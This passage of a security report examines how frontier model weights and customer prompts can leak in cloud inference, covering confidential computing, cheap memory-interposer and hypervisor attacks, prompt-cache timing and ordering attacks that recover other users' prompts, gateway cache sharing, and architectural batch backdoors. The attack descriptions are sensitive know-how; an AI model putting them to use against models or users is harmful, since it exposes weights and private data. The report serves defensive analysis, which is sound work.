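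Tenants are responsible for protecting network traffic between their applications, including the intermediate results exchanged when the 1 TB model runs across two H100 machines.

### The case for confidential computing

A tenant with a dedicated host shares it with no other customers, but advocates of confidential computing emphasise that the provider's administrators still run it. NVIDIA argues that a model's owner cannot be sure that an administrator, the host's operating system or the hypervisor will not copy the model. Confidential computing treats all three as untrusted. AWS also restricts what its operators can do, but its customers largely have to trust that it does so. Attestation gives a developer evidence to check before it releases the key to the model weights.

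A developer could therefore place its weights on machines it does not control. NVIDIA gives the example of organisations that keep patient records or other sensitive data outside the public cloud. Such an organisation could run a developer's secret model in its own datacentre without being able to copy the weights.

*Security Model*, by the AI developer Cohere, describes a commercial service of this kind, in which the company runs its models in confidential virtual machines with attested NVIDIA GPUs. The customer's computer checks the attestation, then encrypts each prompt with keys generated inside the protected environment. Cohere says that neither its own staff nor the cloud provider can read the prompts or the answers.

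Cohere still gives each customer dedicated, single-tenant infrastructure, and says this is why other tenants cannot read the customer's data. The remaining risks it names include side channels, deep physical access to the hardware, and observation of the timing and size of requests. Cohere may have other reasons for using separate machines, such as predictable speed, but its design suggests that even a company selling confidential computing does not consider it a complete replacement for dedicated hardware. NVIDIA offers AI developers a similar combination, where they control dedicated hosts and use confidential computing to exclude the infrastructure provider.

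NVIDIA acknowledges that confidential computing does not fix flaws in the tenant's own software. If an attacker tricks the model server into sending out its weights, the hardware will not prevent it. The provider can also still shut the machine down.

### How much it slows a model

Asad and Grunseid ran models with and without confidential computing on the same machine, which had two Intel processors with TDX and eight Nvidia B200 GPUs.

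| Model and workload | GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), mostly generating text | 4 | About 1.5% |
| The same | 8 | About 3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120 billion), answering requests | 1 | About 2% |
| Qwen3-8B, answering requests with unmodified software | 1 | 35–39% |
| Training of in-house models of 41 and 43 billion parameters | 8 | 10–13% |

The slowdown comes from communication, while the GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed. Sending a task from the CPU to the GPU normally takes 3.5 microseconds, and confidential computing adds about 12 more. A test program modelled on text generation submitted about 181 tasks per step, and each step took 2.4 times as long with confidential computing on. When the program recorded the tasks in advance and submitted them together, the slowdown fell to 4 percent. On a single GPU, this technique and some corrections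 to the serving software reduced the loss to under 1 percent.

Encrypted traffic between GPUs is the other main cause of lost speed. Using more GPUs than a model needs creates more of this traffic, which is why MiniMax-M2.7 lost more speed on eight GPUs than on four. This traffic also causes the slowdown in training.

NVIDIA claims that GPUs running confidential computing reach up to 98 percent of their unprotected performance, which fits the better results in the table. However, NVIDIA sells the GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so neither source is independent. Asad and Grunseid did not measure startup, attestation or traffic between machines, so their figures do not cover a model split across two machines. They also found that the protection disables detailed tools for measuring GPU performance, because those tools could leak data.

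For a developer with well-tuned software, a 3 percent loss means renting about three extra machines for every hundred.

### Physical attacks on the server's memory

The CPU encrypts data before sending it to the server's ordinary memory, but current designs omit some protections so that they can encrypt large amounts of memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognise repeated values. The CPU also cannot check whether the data it reads back is the latest version. An attacker can exploit either weakness with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

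Keysight (2025) described two such attacks. Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same memory cell, so an attacker can replace current data with an older encrypted copy. WireTap only observes the traffic. Both attacks worked against SGX, an Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) then adapted WireTap's approach to DDR5, the current generation of server memory. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) disclosed the newest attack, *DDRop*, in September.

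| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under $50 | Read and changed SGX data; forged AMD attestation |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Forged SGX attestation |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted Intel attestation keys and signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine; passed NVIDIA's attestation without protection |
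| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Read an Intel confidential virtual machine's memory; forged Intel attestation |

TEE.fail and DDRop also require control of the host's operating system or hypervisor. A remote neighbour cannot insert a circuit board, but a technician working with an administrator could. Schneier (2025) wrote in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail takes three minutes. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that DDRop takes minutes to install and that the attacker can then do the rest through software. An attacker could also modify a memory module before it reaches the datacentre.

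DDRop makes selected writes to memory disappear. When the CPU's protected software tries to clear a new page table for a confidential virtual machine, the old contents remain. An attacker can prepare those contents to give one of their own virtual machines access to any part of the host's memory. The attacker then corrupts the settings of the victim's virtual machine. Each attempt has a 50 percent chance of turning on a debugging mode that lets the hypervisor read the victim's data.

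A stronger memory-integrity mode on Intel processors would stop this attack on other tenants, but an attacker could still give its own virtual machine the fingerprint of a trusted one. De Meulemeester and colleagues do not describe a test on GPUs. However, a confidential virtual machine holds the weights before they reach the GPU, so reading the virtual machine's memory could expose them.

### When a forged attestation reaches the GPU

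TEE.fail observed Intel's attestation software creating a signature. The software looked up values in a table, and repeated encrypted values revealed which ones it had used. TEE.fail used this to recover the key that an Intel processor uses to vouch for its attestation. With that key, an attacker could sign false reports for unprotected software running on any computer.

Chuang and colleagues also presented an NVIDIA attestation report from another computer as their own. The GPU's report was genuine, but their forged Intel report hid that the GPU was elsewhere. This let them run a language-model application outside any protected environment and still pass the NVIDIA check. They demonstrated this on dstack, a toolkit for running applications in confidential virtual machines. Other systems may tie the CPU and GPU reports together more firmly.

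This weakens the distinction between physical and remote attacks. An attacker could buy a server, extract its attestation key in private, and use it to forge a report to a key service anywhere in the world. A guard at the developer's datacentre would not prevent this, because the attacker would not need to touch the machine running the model. The attacker would still need a copy of the encrypted weights and a way to contact the key service, but if the service accepted the forged report, it would release the weight key.

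A key service can reduce this risk by accepting only listed CPUs that the developer knows are in a secure building. Chuang and colleagues report that several services are introducing such lists or other ways to verify a machine's location. Dedicated hardware makes a list easier to maintain, because a developer that always rents the same hosts knows which CPUs to expect. On shared infrastructure, a virtual machine may start on a different host each time.

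Intel and AMD have not offered a fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel said that an update could not change how its current processors encrypt memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP is not designed to stop physical attacks. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies take the same position on DDRop.

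### Attacks by whoever controls the host

Other attacks need no equipment in the building. *StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, describes an attack on AMD's confidential virtual machines in which the hypervisor changes an undocumented processor setting. This shifts the victim's stack pointer, which a program uses to find its temporary data and the point to return to after finishing a task. The attacker can therefore change the data a program uses or make it run the wrong instructions.

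Researchers used StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors, to recover a 2,048-bit RSA private key from one faulty signature and to run their own code in the kernel of a protected virtual machine (The Hacker News, 2026). The flaw affects processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. AMD released updates for it in July and October 2025, before the researchers made it public.

Two more attacks interfere with the processor as it starts. During startup, AMD's security processor sets up a table recording which virtual machine owns each page of memory. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how malicious firmware can redirect the security processor's messages so the table never gets the correct contents. The processor still reports that the protection is working, but the hypervisor can then read and change protected memory and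 forge attestation. Fabricked worked every time on Zen 5 processors, and AMD also issued updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4.

XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a variation in which the messages go to a device the attacker controls. The device lets the security processor's checks pass while the table remains unprotected. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* also covers Skyfall, an attack that reads protected data but requires control of only the hypervisor. AMD dated its first updates for both attacks August 12, 2026, but planned to give server makers further firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Tenants also have to wait for their provider to install such updates.

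An ordinary neighbour cannot use any of these software attacks, because they all require control of the hypervisor. A neighbour that escaped from its virtual machine would have that control, and could use StackWarp or Skyfall on a host without the updates. Fabricked and Mior would be harder, because the neighbour would also have to replace the host's firmware and get the machine to restart. The provider's administrators may already have all the access these attacks require.

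None of the published tests of these four attacks involved copying weights from a GPU. But Gu and colleagues warn that a compromise of the confidential virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection, because that machine configures the GPU and handles the weights before they reach it. An attacker who could run code in the virtual machine's kernel, as with StackWarp, could probably copy the weights as they passed through.

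### RAND's conditions and the gaps in Blackwell

For SL4, RAND asks for confidential computing that meets three conditions. The protected environment must resist physical attack, the keys to the weights must exist only inside it, and it must run audited code that can output only the model's responses.

Current products do not meet the first condition by themselves, because attackers have defeated the CPU protections with cheap equipment and the chipmakers do not claim to stop such attacks. A developer also has to rely on the building's security and on controls over who can touch the servers.

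The arrangement NVIDIA describes does not meet a strict reading of the second condition either. A key service outside the virtual machine holds the weight key and sends it in after attestation. Someone who broke into that service could take the key without attacking the protected hardware. Running the key service in its own protected environment would reduce the risk, but the service would then depend on the same kind of attestation.

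Attestation helps with the third condition because it identifies the code that is running, but someone still has to establish that the code is safe. Cohere publishes its source code so that outsiders can inspect it and confirm that it matches the attested version, but it cannot do this for some firmware from its hardware and cloud suppliers. Gu and colleagues found that most of NVIDIA's protection system is also closed, and had to infer much of its design from patents and the messages between its parts.

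In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues identify further gaps, noting that Blackwell relies on the CPU's protected environment to isolate GPU memory and verify code. They want the accelerator to control access to its own memory, so that even a fully compromised host could not read it. In NVIDIA's procedure, the CPU's virtual machine decrypts the weights first. Under the proposed design, only the accelerator would decrypt them, so an attack such as StackWarp could not collect readable weights from the CPU.

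They also worry about composition attacks, in which a host combines several approved operations to extract data that none of them would reveal separately. The accelerator could defend against this by checking the order of operations as well as each operation. Thiergart and colleagues cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does this without needing to trust the CPU. Another possible defence is to combine the operations into larger units and verify that no sequence of these units can leak data.

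### Which attackers each measure stops

The table compares a host with one tenant and no confidential computing to a confidential virtual machine on a shared host.

| Attacker | Host with one tenant | Confidential virtual machine on a shared host |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour using a side channel | Stopped | Some leaks remain |
| Neighbour with a flaw in the hypervisor | Stopped | Needs a second flaw, in the CPU's protection |
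| Provider's administrator, working remotely | Not stopped | Needs a flaw in the CPU's protection |
| Technician with access to the server and its software | Not stopped | Can succeed with cheap equipment |
| Thief with access to stored files | Depends on who can obtain the key | Needs the key or a forged attestation |
| Attacker who takes over the model server | Not stopped | Not stopped |

Confidential computing therefore complements dedicated hardware. A dedicated host is the more reliable protection against neighbours, because it does not depend on the CPU having no undiscovered flaws. But administrators can still read a dedicated host's memory unless it also uses confidential computing, in which case they have to find a flaw or get physical access.

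For a developer whose models already fill whole machines, combining dedicated hardware with confidential computing adds only a slowdown of a few percent and the work of running a key service. Even at SL3, confidential computing would be a useful precaution against a bribed administrator. At SL4 and SL5, attackers may be able to reach the servers or forge attestation, so the developer also needs a secure room and a list of approved CPUs.

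An organisation with a small model may find a whole eight-GPU host too expensive. Renting one GPU with a confidential virtual machine would give it substantial protection against another tenant who breaks into the host. The organisation would still be exposed to side-channel attacks, so it would need encryption libraries that resist them and would have to check that the provider installs processor updates promptly.

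## What can leak between organisations that use the same model service?

A developer that owns every machine holding its weights may still serve thousands of organisations from one copy of the model. The main concern is then the customers' data, because the service combines their requests to save money. In 2024, researchers found that at seven commercial providers, one customer could detect whether another had recently sent a particular text.

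### How one copy serves many customers

A language model processes the whole prompt, then writes its answer one token at a time. For each token it computes intermediate results, called keys and values, and stores them in the key-value cache for use with later tokens. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives their size as roughly 1 MB per token, so a 5,000-token document would take about 5 GB.

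Batching means running many customers' requests through the model together. On a machine with eight H200s, each GPU takes about 26 milliseconds to read its share of the 1 TB model. If the model uses all its weights for every token, a customer alone on the machine would get at most about 38 tokens per second. With 100 requests in the batch, each pass through the weights produces 100 tokens instead of one.

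Servers also use prompt caching, which means reusing keys and values when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. A token's keys and values depend on every token before it, so servers can reuse them only up to the first difference between the prompts. Two prompts with the same long instructions and different final questions can share almost all their keys and values. OpenAI turns caching on by default and charges up to 95 percent less for reused input. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* says caching can shorten the wait for the first token by up to 80 percent.

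### What a fast answer reveals

If customers share a cache, an attacker can send a guess at another customer's prompt and measure how long the first token of the answer takes to arrive. A fast response suggests that someone recently sent a prompt with the same opening, but it doesn't show who sent it.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether commercial services leaked information this way. One of their accounts acted as the victim and sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. Another account sent a prompt with the same first 95 percent. The researchers compared 250 response times for this matching prompt with 250 for entirely new prompts. They reported caching only if chance alone would produce such a difference less than once in 100 million tests.

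Tests of 17 providers in September and early October 2024 detected caching at eight. Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate shared caches between unrelated customers. The eighth, Anthropic, shared caches only within an organisation, as its documentation said.

When OpenAI launched prompt caching, it said that organisations do not share caches. The audit confirmed this for OpenAI's chat model but found a cache shared between organisations in its embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. A customer therefore needs to know which products a provider's promise covers.

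The researchers reported the problem to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes. OpenAI fixed its embedding model. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks directly in late 2025 and found no sharing between accounts, so Fireworks appears to have fixed the problem too.

Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that the time difference behind this leak was clearer with longer shared openings and larger models, while faster GPUs reduced it. Under heavy load the difference disappeared, because requests spent most of their time waiting in a queue. Gu and colleagues had found no clear effect of model size at Fireworks, perhaps because the provider runs its larger models on more GPUs.

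### Reconstructing a whole prompt

An attacker would learn far more by recovering unknown text. In principle, they could try different next tokens, keep the one that extends the match, and repeat. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) proposed a search of this kind. Gu and colleagues considered it unlikely to threaten real services, because its demonstration ran without network delays, required clearing the cache between measurements, and took more than 200 measurements per token. Gu and colleagues could not extract prompts from commercial services either, because one extra matching token made too little difference to the response time, and each guess entered the cache, where it could produce a false match later.

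Wu and colleagues' PromptPeek attack relies on the order in which a server answers requests, so it doesn't need precise timing. It targets SGLang, a program for serving models, which first answers the waiting requests with the longest cached opening. The attacker submits many guesses for the next token in another user's prompt and watches which one the server answers early. A language model on the attacker's own computer suggests likely guesses.

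The researchers tested PromptPeek on a 13-billion-parameter model running on one A100 GPU. Without knowing anything about the prompts, they recovered 1,075 of 1,333 completely and 236 partly, and failed to recover the other 22. Their reported success rate of 95 percent is an average across three types of prompt and includes partial recoveries. A prompt took about 1,500 to 4,800 guesses on average, depending on its type.

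Attackers did better when they knew the template, meaning the fixed wording around a user's details. With it, they recovered all the details in 1,318 of the 1,333 prompts. In one request for a diet and exercise plan, they needed only 60 guesses to learn the user's gender, age, weight and height.

These figures come from tests with only one other user. In a simulation of a busier service, the attack recovered much less text once there were more than 200 users, because new requests pushed the victim's data out of GPU memory. Those users together sent less than one request per second. A large commercial service is much busier, but the attack could still work if the service moves older results to host memory or disk instead of deleting them.

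The researchers informed SGLang's developers, OpenAI, ByteDance and Anthropic. By the time they published, ByteDance had acknowledged the problem and SGLang's developers were discussing changes with them. In 2025, the serving program vLLM received a CVE entry for a similar leak. vLLM's developers then added an optional setting that lets an operator attach a different value to each customer's requests, so that only requests with the same value can share a cache. Pennas and colleagues report that vLLM still does not separate customers by default.

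### Gateways that undo the separation

Many organisations reach models through a gateway such as OpenRouter, which offers many providers' models through one account. The gateway usually forwards requests under its own account with the provider. A provider that keeps a separate cache for each organisation then treats all of the gateway's customers as one organisation, so they share a cache.

Fahey found that two OpenRouter accounts could share a cache at all three providers that had kept accounts separate when he used them directly. Some providers report with each answer how many tokens they reused from the cache, which reveals a match even when the service is too busy for response times to reveal it. At Groq, every response that included this count showed a match with the other account's prompt, compared with 4.8 percent of responses at OpenAI.

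*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 of the most heavily used models on OpenRouter in summer 2026. It found sharing between accounts for 12 models, which carried about a third of the 28 models' traffic. One model showed no sharing on the route tested. The other 15 gave inconclusive results or went untested, and the researchers used only one pair of accounts, so the true extent of sharing could be quite different.

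Researchers tested five open-source gateway programs. None gave each customer a separate provider account by default, and all five exposed customers to one another when those customers shared an account at OpenAI or Anthropic. A large gateway could not easily fix this by opening more accounts. Anthropic separates caches by workspace but allows only 100 workspaces per organisation. OpenAI separates caches by organisation, and its customers cannot create additional organisations themselves.

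An attacker on such a gateway could confirm that someone is using a particular confidential document or set of instructions. Recovering unknown text is harder. The researchers hid a sequence of eight words, each chosen from four known options, in one account and recovered all eight from another account in 258 requests, including checks. With 2,048 options for each word, the same method would have needed 98,370 requests. They found no reliable way to extract arbitrary text from a commercial service.

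Coding assistants may make attacks easier, because they put long, publicly known instructions before the user's request. All 17 examples that Sun and colleagues collected were long enough to meet common minimum lengths for caching. An attacker can copy the public part and start guessing where the private part begins. OpenRouter customers can avoid sharing a cache with one another by connecting their own provider accounts, which kept caches separate in both studies.

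### Mix-ups caused by ordinary bugs

In March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traced this to a bug in an open-source library. OpenAI's servers used the library to fetch user information from Redis, a data store, over a shared pool of connections. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection and went to the next request that used it. Usually this caused an error, but if the reply was the expected type of data, the server treated it as the new user's data.

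A change OpenAI made at 1 a.m. Pacific time on March 20 caused many more request cancellations. The bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2 percent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. The details included names, email and payment addresses, card types, expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. Some users may also have seen the first message of another person's new conversation. OpenAI believed that very few people's details had reached someone else.

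The faulty software managed user information and did not run the model, so dedicated GPUs would have made no difference. OpenAI fixed the library and added checks that the data returned belongs to the user who asked for it. These checks take little work and can catch mix-ups whose cause is still unknown.

Requests can also affect each other inside a batch. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who can alter a model's architecture can read other users' prompts and answers in the same batch, or control the answers. This is mainly a risk for platforms that run models uploaded by strangers. A developer that serves its own model would be vulnerable if an insider or a compromised supplier altered it.

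The researchers also found more than 200 models on Hugging Face that accidentally leak information between requests in the same batch. The cause is dynamic quantization, which rounds numbers to save memory and computing, and bases the rounding on the data being processed. If the rounding is set for the whole batch at once, one customer's text can slightly change another's results, which is much less serious than exposing a prompt. The researchers also built a tool that analyses a model before use and can prove that requests in a batch do not affect each other.

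### Customers' own weights on a shared server

Many customers train a provider's model further on their own data. If this training changes all the weights, each customer needs a full copy of the model. LoRA, a method introduced in 2021, leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. According to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025), an adapter is usually about 1 percent of the model's size. A server can keep thousands of adapters in memory and process requests for different adapters in the same batch.

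If a server applied the wrong adapter, one customer would receive answers from a model trained on another's data. An intruder who took over the server could copy every adapter it held. At one gigabit per second, copying a 2 GB adapter would take 16 seconds. If an egress limit made copying the whole model take 500 days, copying that adapter would still take only one day.

Some methods save memory by extracting a common component from many customers' adapters. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) warns that this may weaken the separation between customers, because the component comes from their private adapters.

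The provider can normally read any adapter on its servers. *Symbiosis* (2025) describes a design that keeps the adapter on the customer's own machine while the provider runs the main model. Even then, the provider could work out the adapter's weights by comparing the numbers that enter it with those that come out. As a defence, the paper proposes that the customer add random noise to the numbers it sends and remove the noise's effect afterwards. Other customers do not see these numbers, so only the provider could carry out this attack.

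Confidential computing could also protect adapters from the provider. But *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) points out that approval for a model service has to cover the model files, settings and adapters as well as the software that loads them, since approved software could otherwise run with the wrong adapter.

### What each remedy closes

A dedicated endpoint is a running copy of the model that answers only one organisation's requests. It may still run on a machine with other tenants.

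| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each organisation | One organisation detecting another's prompts through the cache | Sharing between customers of one gateway; software mix-ups | Reuse of openings common to several organisations |
| Separate cache for each end customer | The same, including behind a gateway | Software mix-ups, including within a batch | Reuse of openings common to several customers |
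| No prompt caching | All leaks through the prompt cache | Software mix-ups, including within a batch | Faster first tokens and discounts on repeated input |
| Dedicated endpoint | Other organisations sharing its cache, batches or loaded adapters | Shared login, billing and data systems; any other tenants on the machine | Capacity that others could use when the organisation is idle |
| Dedicated machine | The same, and attacks from other tenants on the host or GPU | Shared login, billing and data systems; the provider's access | The machine's entire spare capacity |

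Providers now commonly separate caches by organisation. Pennas and colleagues report that OpenAI does this, while Anthropic, Azure, Amazon and Google separate them by workspace, subscription, account or project. An organisation that buys directly from one of these providers therefore gets this protection without paying for a dedicated endpoint.

The estimated cost of stricter separation depends on how much text customers have in common. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches for each user to keep much of the benefit of caching, because different users rarely send the same long opening. Sun and colleagues modelled conversations that all began with one of five coding assistants' public instructions, and found that complete separation cost 2.3 to 3.1 times as much as sharing everything. When customers shared only the public instructions, the cost rose by 1.7 to 2.5 percent and the cache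 exposed no private text. Complete separation would add less than the higher figures suggest for a company that sends thousands of prompts with the same opening, because it can reuse its own results.

Sharing public text safely requires knowing which text is public. An operator can register approved openings, as in that model, or use software to find private passages, as *CachePrune* (2026) proposes. CacheSolidarity tries to avoid judging the content. When a second user reuses a stored opening, the system stops other users from matching anything beyond that point. It allowed up to 70 percent more reuse than a separate cache for each user. However, an attacker can still succeed by guessing correctly the first time, which the researchers estimate would work on about 3 percent of prompts containing private information.

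A provider could also delay answers that use the cache so that they take as long as uncached ones. It would still save computation, but customers would no longer get faster answers. The provider would also have to hide reused-token counts and cache discounts, because either would reveal a match.

A dedicated endpoint makes most sense for an organisation that worries about batching mistakes or has valuable adapters. An endpoint for the 1 TB model would already fill a machine, but one for a small model might use only part of a GPU, so the organisation would have to ask for the whole machine to keep other tenants off it. If the organisation serves its own customers from the endpoint, it also has to separate their caches, or the customers could detect each other's prompts.

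## What risks remain when a machine has only one tenant?

A developer that rents a whole machine keeps other customers' programs off it. But the provider still runs the machine, and other customers may use it before and after the developer does. The machine also depends on storage, networks and login systems that many customers share. In 2023, intruders used one stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organisations, and they did not need to share a machine with any of them.

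### The people and systems that run the machine

An attacker who took over the provider's management plane might not need access to the developer's host to steal the weights. They could start a new machine with permission to read the developer's weight files, or attach a copy of the developer's disk to their own machine. Neither action would appear in the logs on the developer's host.

The provider's technicians can open a server, its administrators can use the management tools, and its engineers write the software that limits what administrators can do. AWS's limits on its operators are a good defence against one dishonest administrator. But AWS also writes and updates the firmware that enforces those limits, so customers rely on AWS to check its own engineers' changes.

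Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small computer on the main board with its own software and network connection. Administrators use it to restart the server, reinstall its operating system or update its firmware remotely, even when the server is switched off. An attacker who controls it can do the same, and the tenant's security software may not notice because it runs on the main processors. Providers therefore need to keep these controllers on a network that no tenant can reach. Otherwise, an attacker on one customer's machine might be able to take over another customer's dedicated host.

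### One stolen signing key

Cloud services usually check a user's password once and then issue a token, a digitally signed pass that the user's software presents with each request. Other services check the signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone who has the signing key can therefore make valid tokens in other people's names.

The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel called the Cyber Safety Review Board, describes how a group called Storm-0558 broke into Microsoft's email service. Investigators link the group to the Chinese government. The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had planned to retire in March 2021. The key should not have worked for business email, but a second flaw made that service accept its signatures. The group could then open almost any account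 on the service, anywhere in the world.

It read the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. It had access to some of them for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security team had written an alert based on a detailed log of mailbox access, which Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. The team contacted Microsoft on June 16, 2023, but Microsoft took another ten days to find that the intruders' tokens were signed with its own key. Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations, but when the Cyber Safety Review Board reported in March 2024, the company still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and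 that other cloud providers had security controls Microsoft lacked.

This key gave access to mailboxes, but a similar key would endanger model weights if it could sign passes for the storage service that holds them. A thief could then download the weight files without accessing the developer's dedicated hosts. Copying the 1 TB model in six weeks would require an average of only 2.2 megabits per second. Encrypting the files would help only if the thief could not use another forged pass to get the decryption key.

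The case also shows how much customers depend on their provider's logs. A developer can record what happens on its own machines, but only the provider can record what its administrators and identity systems do.

### What earlier tenants leave behind

An earlier tenant of a machine may leave behind data that a later tenant can read, or an implant (hidden malicious software) that attacks the next tenant.

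Machines that serve models often keep a copy of the weight files on a local drive so that they can restart quickly. Deleting a file usually removes only the record of where it is, and the contents remain until something overwrites them. The provider can overwrite the whole drive or, if the drive encrypts everything it stores, destroy the key, which is much faster. A developer that writes only encrypted weights to the drive, and keeps the key elsewhere, does not have to rely on the provider to erase it.

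Erasing the drives does not remove malicious code from the machine's firmware. Firmware is software stored in chips on the main board, network cards, drives and management controller, and some of it runs before the operating system starts. If a tenant managed to alter the firmware, they might regain control of the machine even after the next tenant installed entirely new software.

A tenant's access to the firmware depends on how they rent the machine. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor blocks access to most of the host's firmware, although a tenant with a whole GPU still controls that GPU directly. On bare metal, no hypervisor blocks that access, so the checks the provider runs between tenants matter more.

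Many chips accept only firmware that their manufacturer has signed. This blocks most changes, but an attacker may find a flaw in the check or install an older signed version with a known weakness. Attestation might not reveal the change, as the Fabricked attack on AMD processors showed.

The danger also depends on how often machines change hands. A developer that reserves the same hosts for three years has handovers only at the start and end, while one that rents extra machines by the hour at busy times may get a different host each day. Repairs are handovers too, because a replacement part may have come from another customer's machine, and a failed drive may leave the building with data still on it.

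### Shared storage and networks

Weight files may sit on the same disks as other organisations' data, because a shared storage service separates customers by permissions. A mistake in those permissions can expose the files no matter how well the developer isolates its hosts. Developers also tend to accumulate copies, such as backups, older versions and duplicates in other regions. Each copy has its own settings, and a mistake in any one of them can expose weights to an attacker.

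The provider's network equipment marks each customer's traffic and delivers it only to that customer's machines. The fast networks between GPU machines are harder for a tenant to protect. They commonly use InfiniBand or RoCE, which let one machine write directly into another's memory without involving the second machine's operating system. A firewall in that operating system cannot filter this traffic, so the tenant relies on the provider's switches and network cards to keep outsiders out.

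An eavesdropper on the link between two machines that share the 1 TB model would mostly see intermediate results, which could reveal customers' data. When a machine loads the weight files from storage, an eavesdropper on that route could collect them unless they stay encrypted until they reach the machine.

### What monitoring reveals

Operators monitor GPUs constantly to find faults. NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter collects measurements such as temperature, memory use, power and errors, and makes them available over the network to other monitoring software. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* reports that Lava, a security company, scanned the internet for these exporters four times between March and May 2026 and found more than 2,000 servers whose measurements anyone could read, with no password or encryption. The measurements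 covered more than 12,000 GPUs belonging to nearly 300 organisations.

The exporters exposed hardware measurements but no model weights. Lava estimated that the GPUs were worth $100 million, or about $8,300 each. They included H100s, H200s and B300s, but the low average suggests that many were cheaper cards that a frontier developer would not use for its largest models.

The measurements could still help an attacker choose a target, because they show what hardware an organisation has and how heavily that hardware is used. Lava also found 12,096 servers that exposed details of their InfiniBand or RoCE network cards through a separate tool, Node Exporter. One response was enough to identify the Dell server model, its operating system, its firmware and a 400-gigabit connection. An attacker who has the exact versions can look up their known flaws instead of testing for them.

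About a quarter of the servers with exposed GPU measurements also exposed debugging functions. An attacker could flood these functions with requests until the exporter ran out of memory and crashed. The operator would then be unable to monitor the GPUs' condition, and the extra load might slow a model on the same machine. NVIDIA rated this flaw 8.2 out of 10 for severity and has fixed it. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) lists a high impact on availability, a low impact on confidentiality and none on data integrity. AMD's equivalent tool had a more serious flaw in May 2026, rated 9.2. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0481* (2026), a remote attacker might have been able to change the GPU's configuration.

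Dedicated hardware would not have prevented the exposure of the DCGM servers, because tenants caused at least some of it. The provider Voltage Park had 71 of the exposed servers on its network and said that its customers had set up the exporter on all of them. Yakir Kadkoda, Lava's chief technology officer, said in Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* that new GPU clouds expand faster than they can secure their systems and that customers often do not know what they are exposing.

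### How closed weights reach cloud platforms

Many organisations use closed models through a cloud provider's service, such as Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft's Foundry. The developer supplies the model, which runs from copies of its weights in the provider's datacentres. Customers pay through their cloud account and receive only the model's answers.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, as available through all three companies' clouds and directly from Anthropic. Anthropic also offers versions for national security work in AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs a security clearance.

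Each provider adds its own staff, management plane and identity system. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so their safety may depend on the least secure provider. According to a security blogger's account, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it becomes easier to attack as it adds computing capacity from providers with uneven security.

### Does a promise to stop thieves cover the cloud provider?

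In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic had promised more than its cloud providers' security allowed. Anthropic made the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a public commitment to keep the risks from its models below acceptable levels. At the policy's ASL-3 security level, Anthropic promised strong protection against most attempts to steal weights, including by "corporate espionage teams". This promise excluded "sophisticated insiders", whom the policy defined as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

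Habryka reasoned as follows:

1. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all compete with Anthropic in AI, so a promise about corporate espionage should cover theft by them.
2. Claude is available in many of these companies' cloud regions, so copies of its weights are probably in many ordinary datacentres.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give a team physical access to the machines and have someone alter the access logs.
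4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights.

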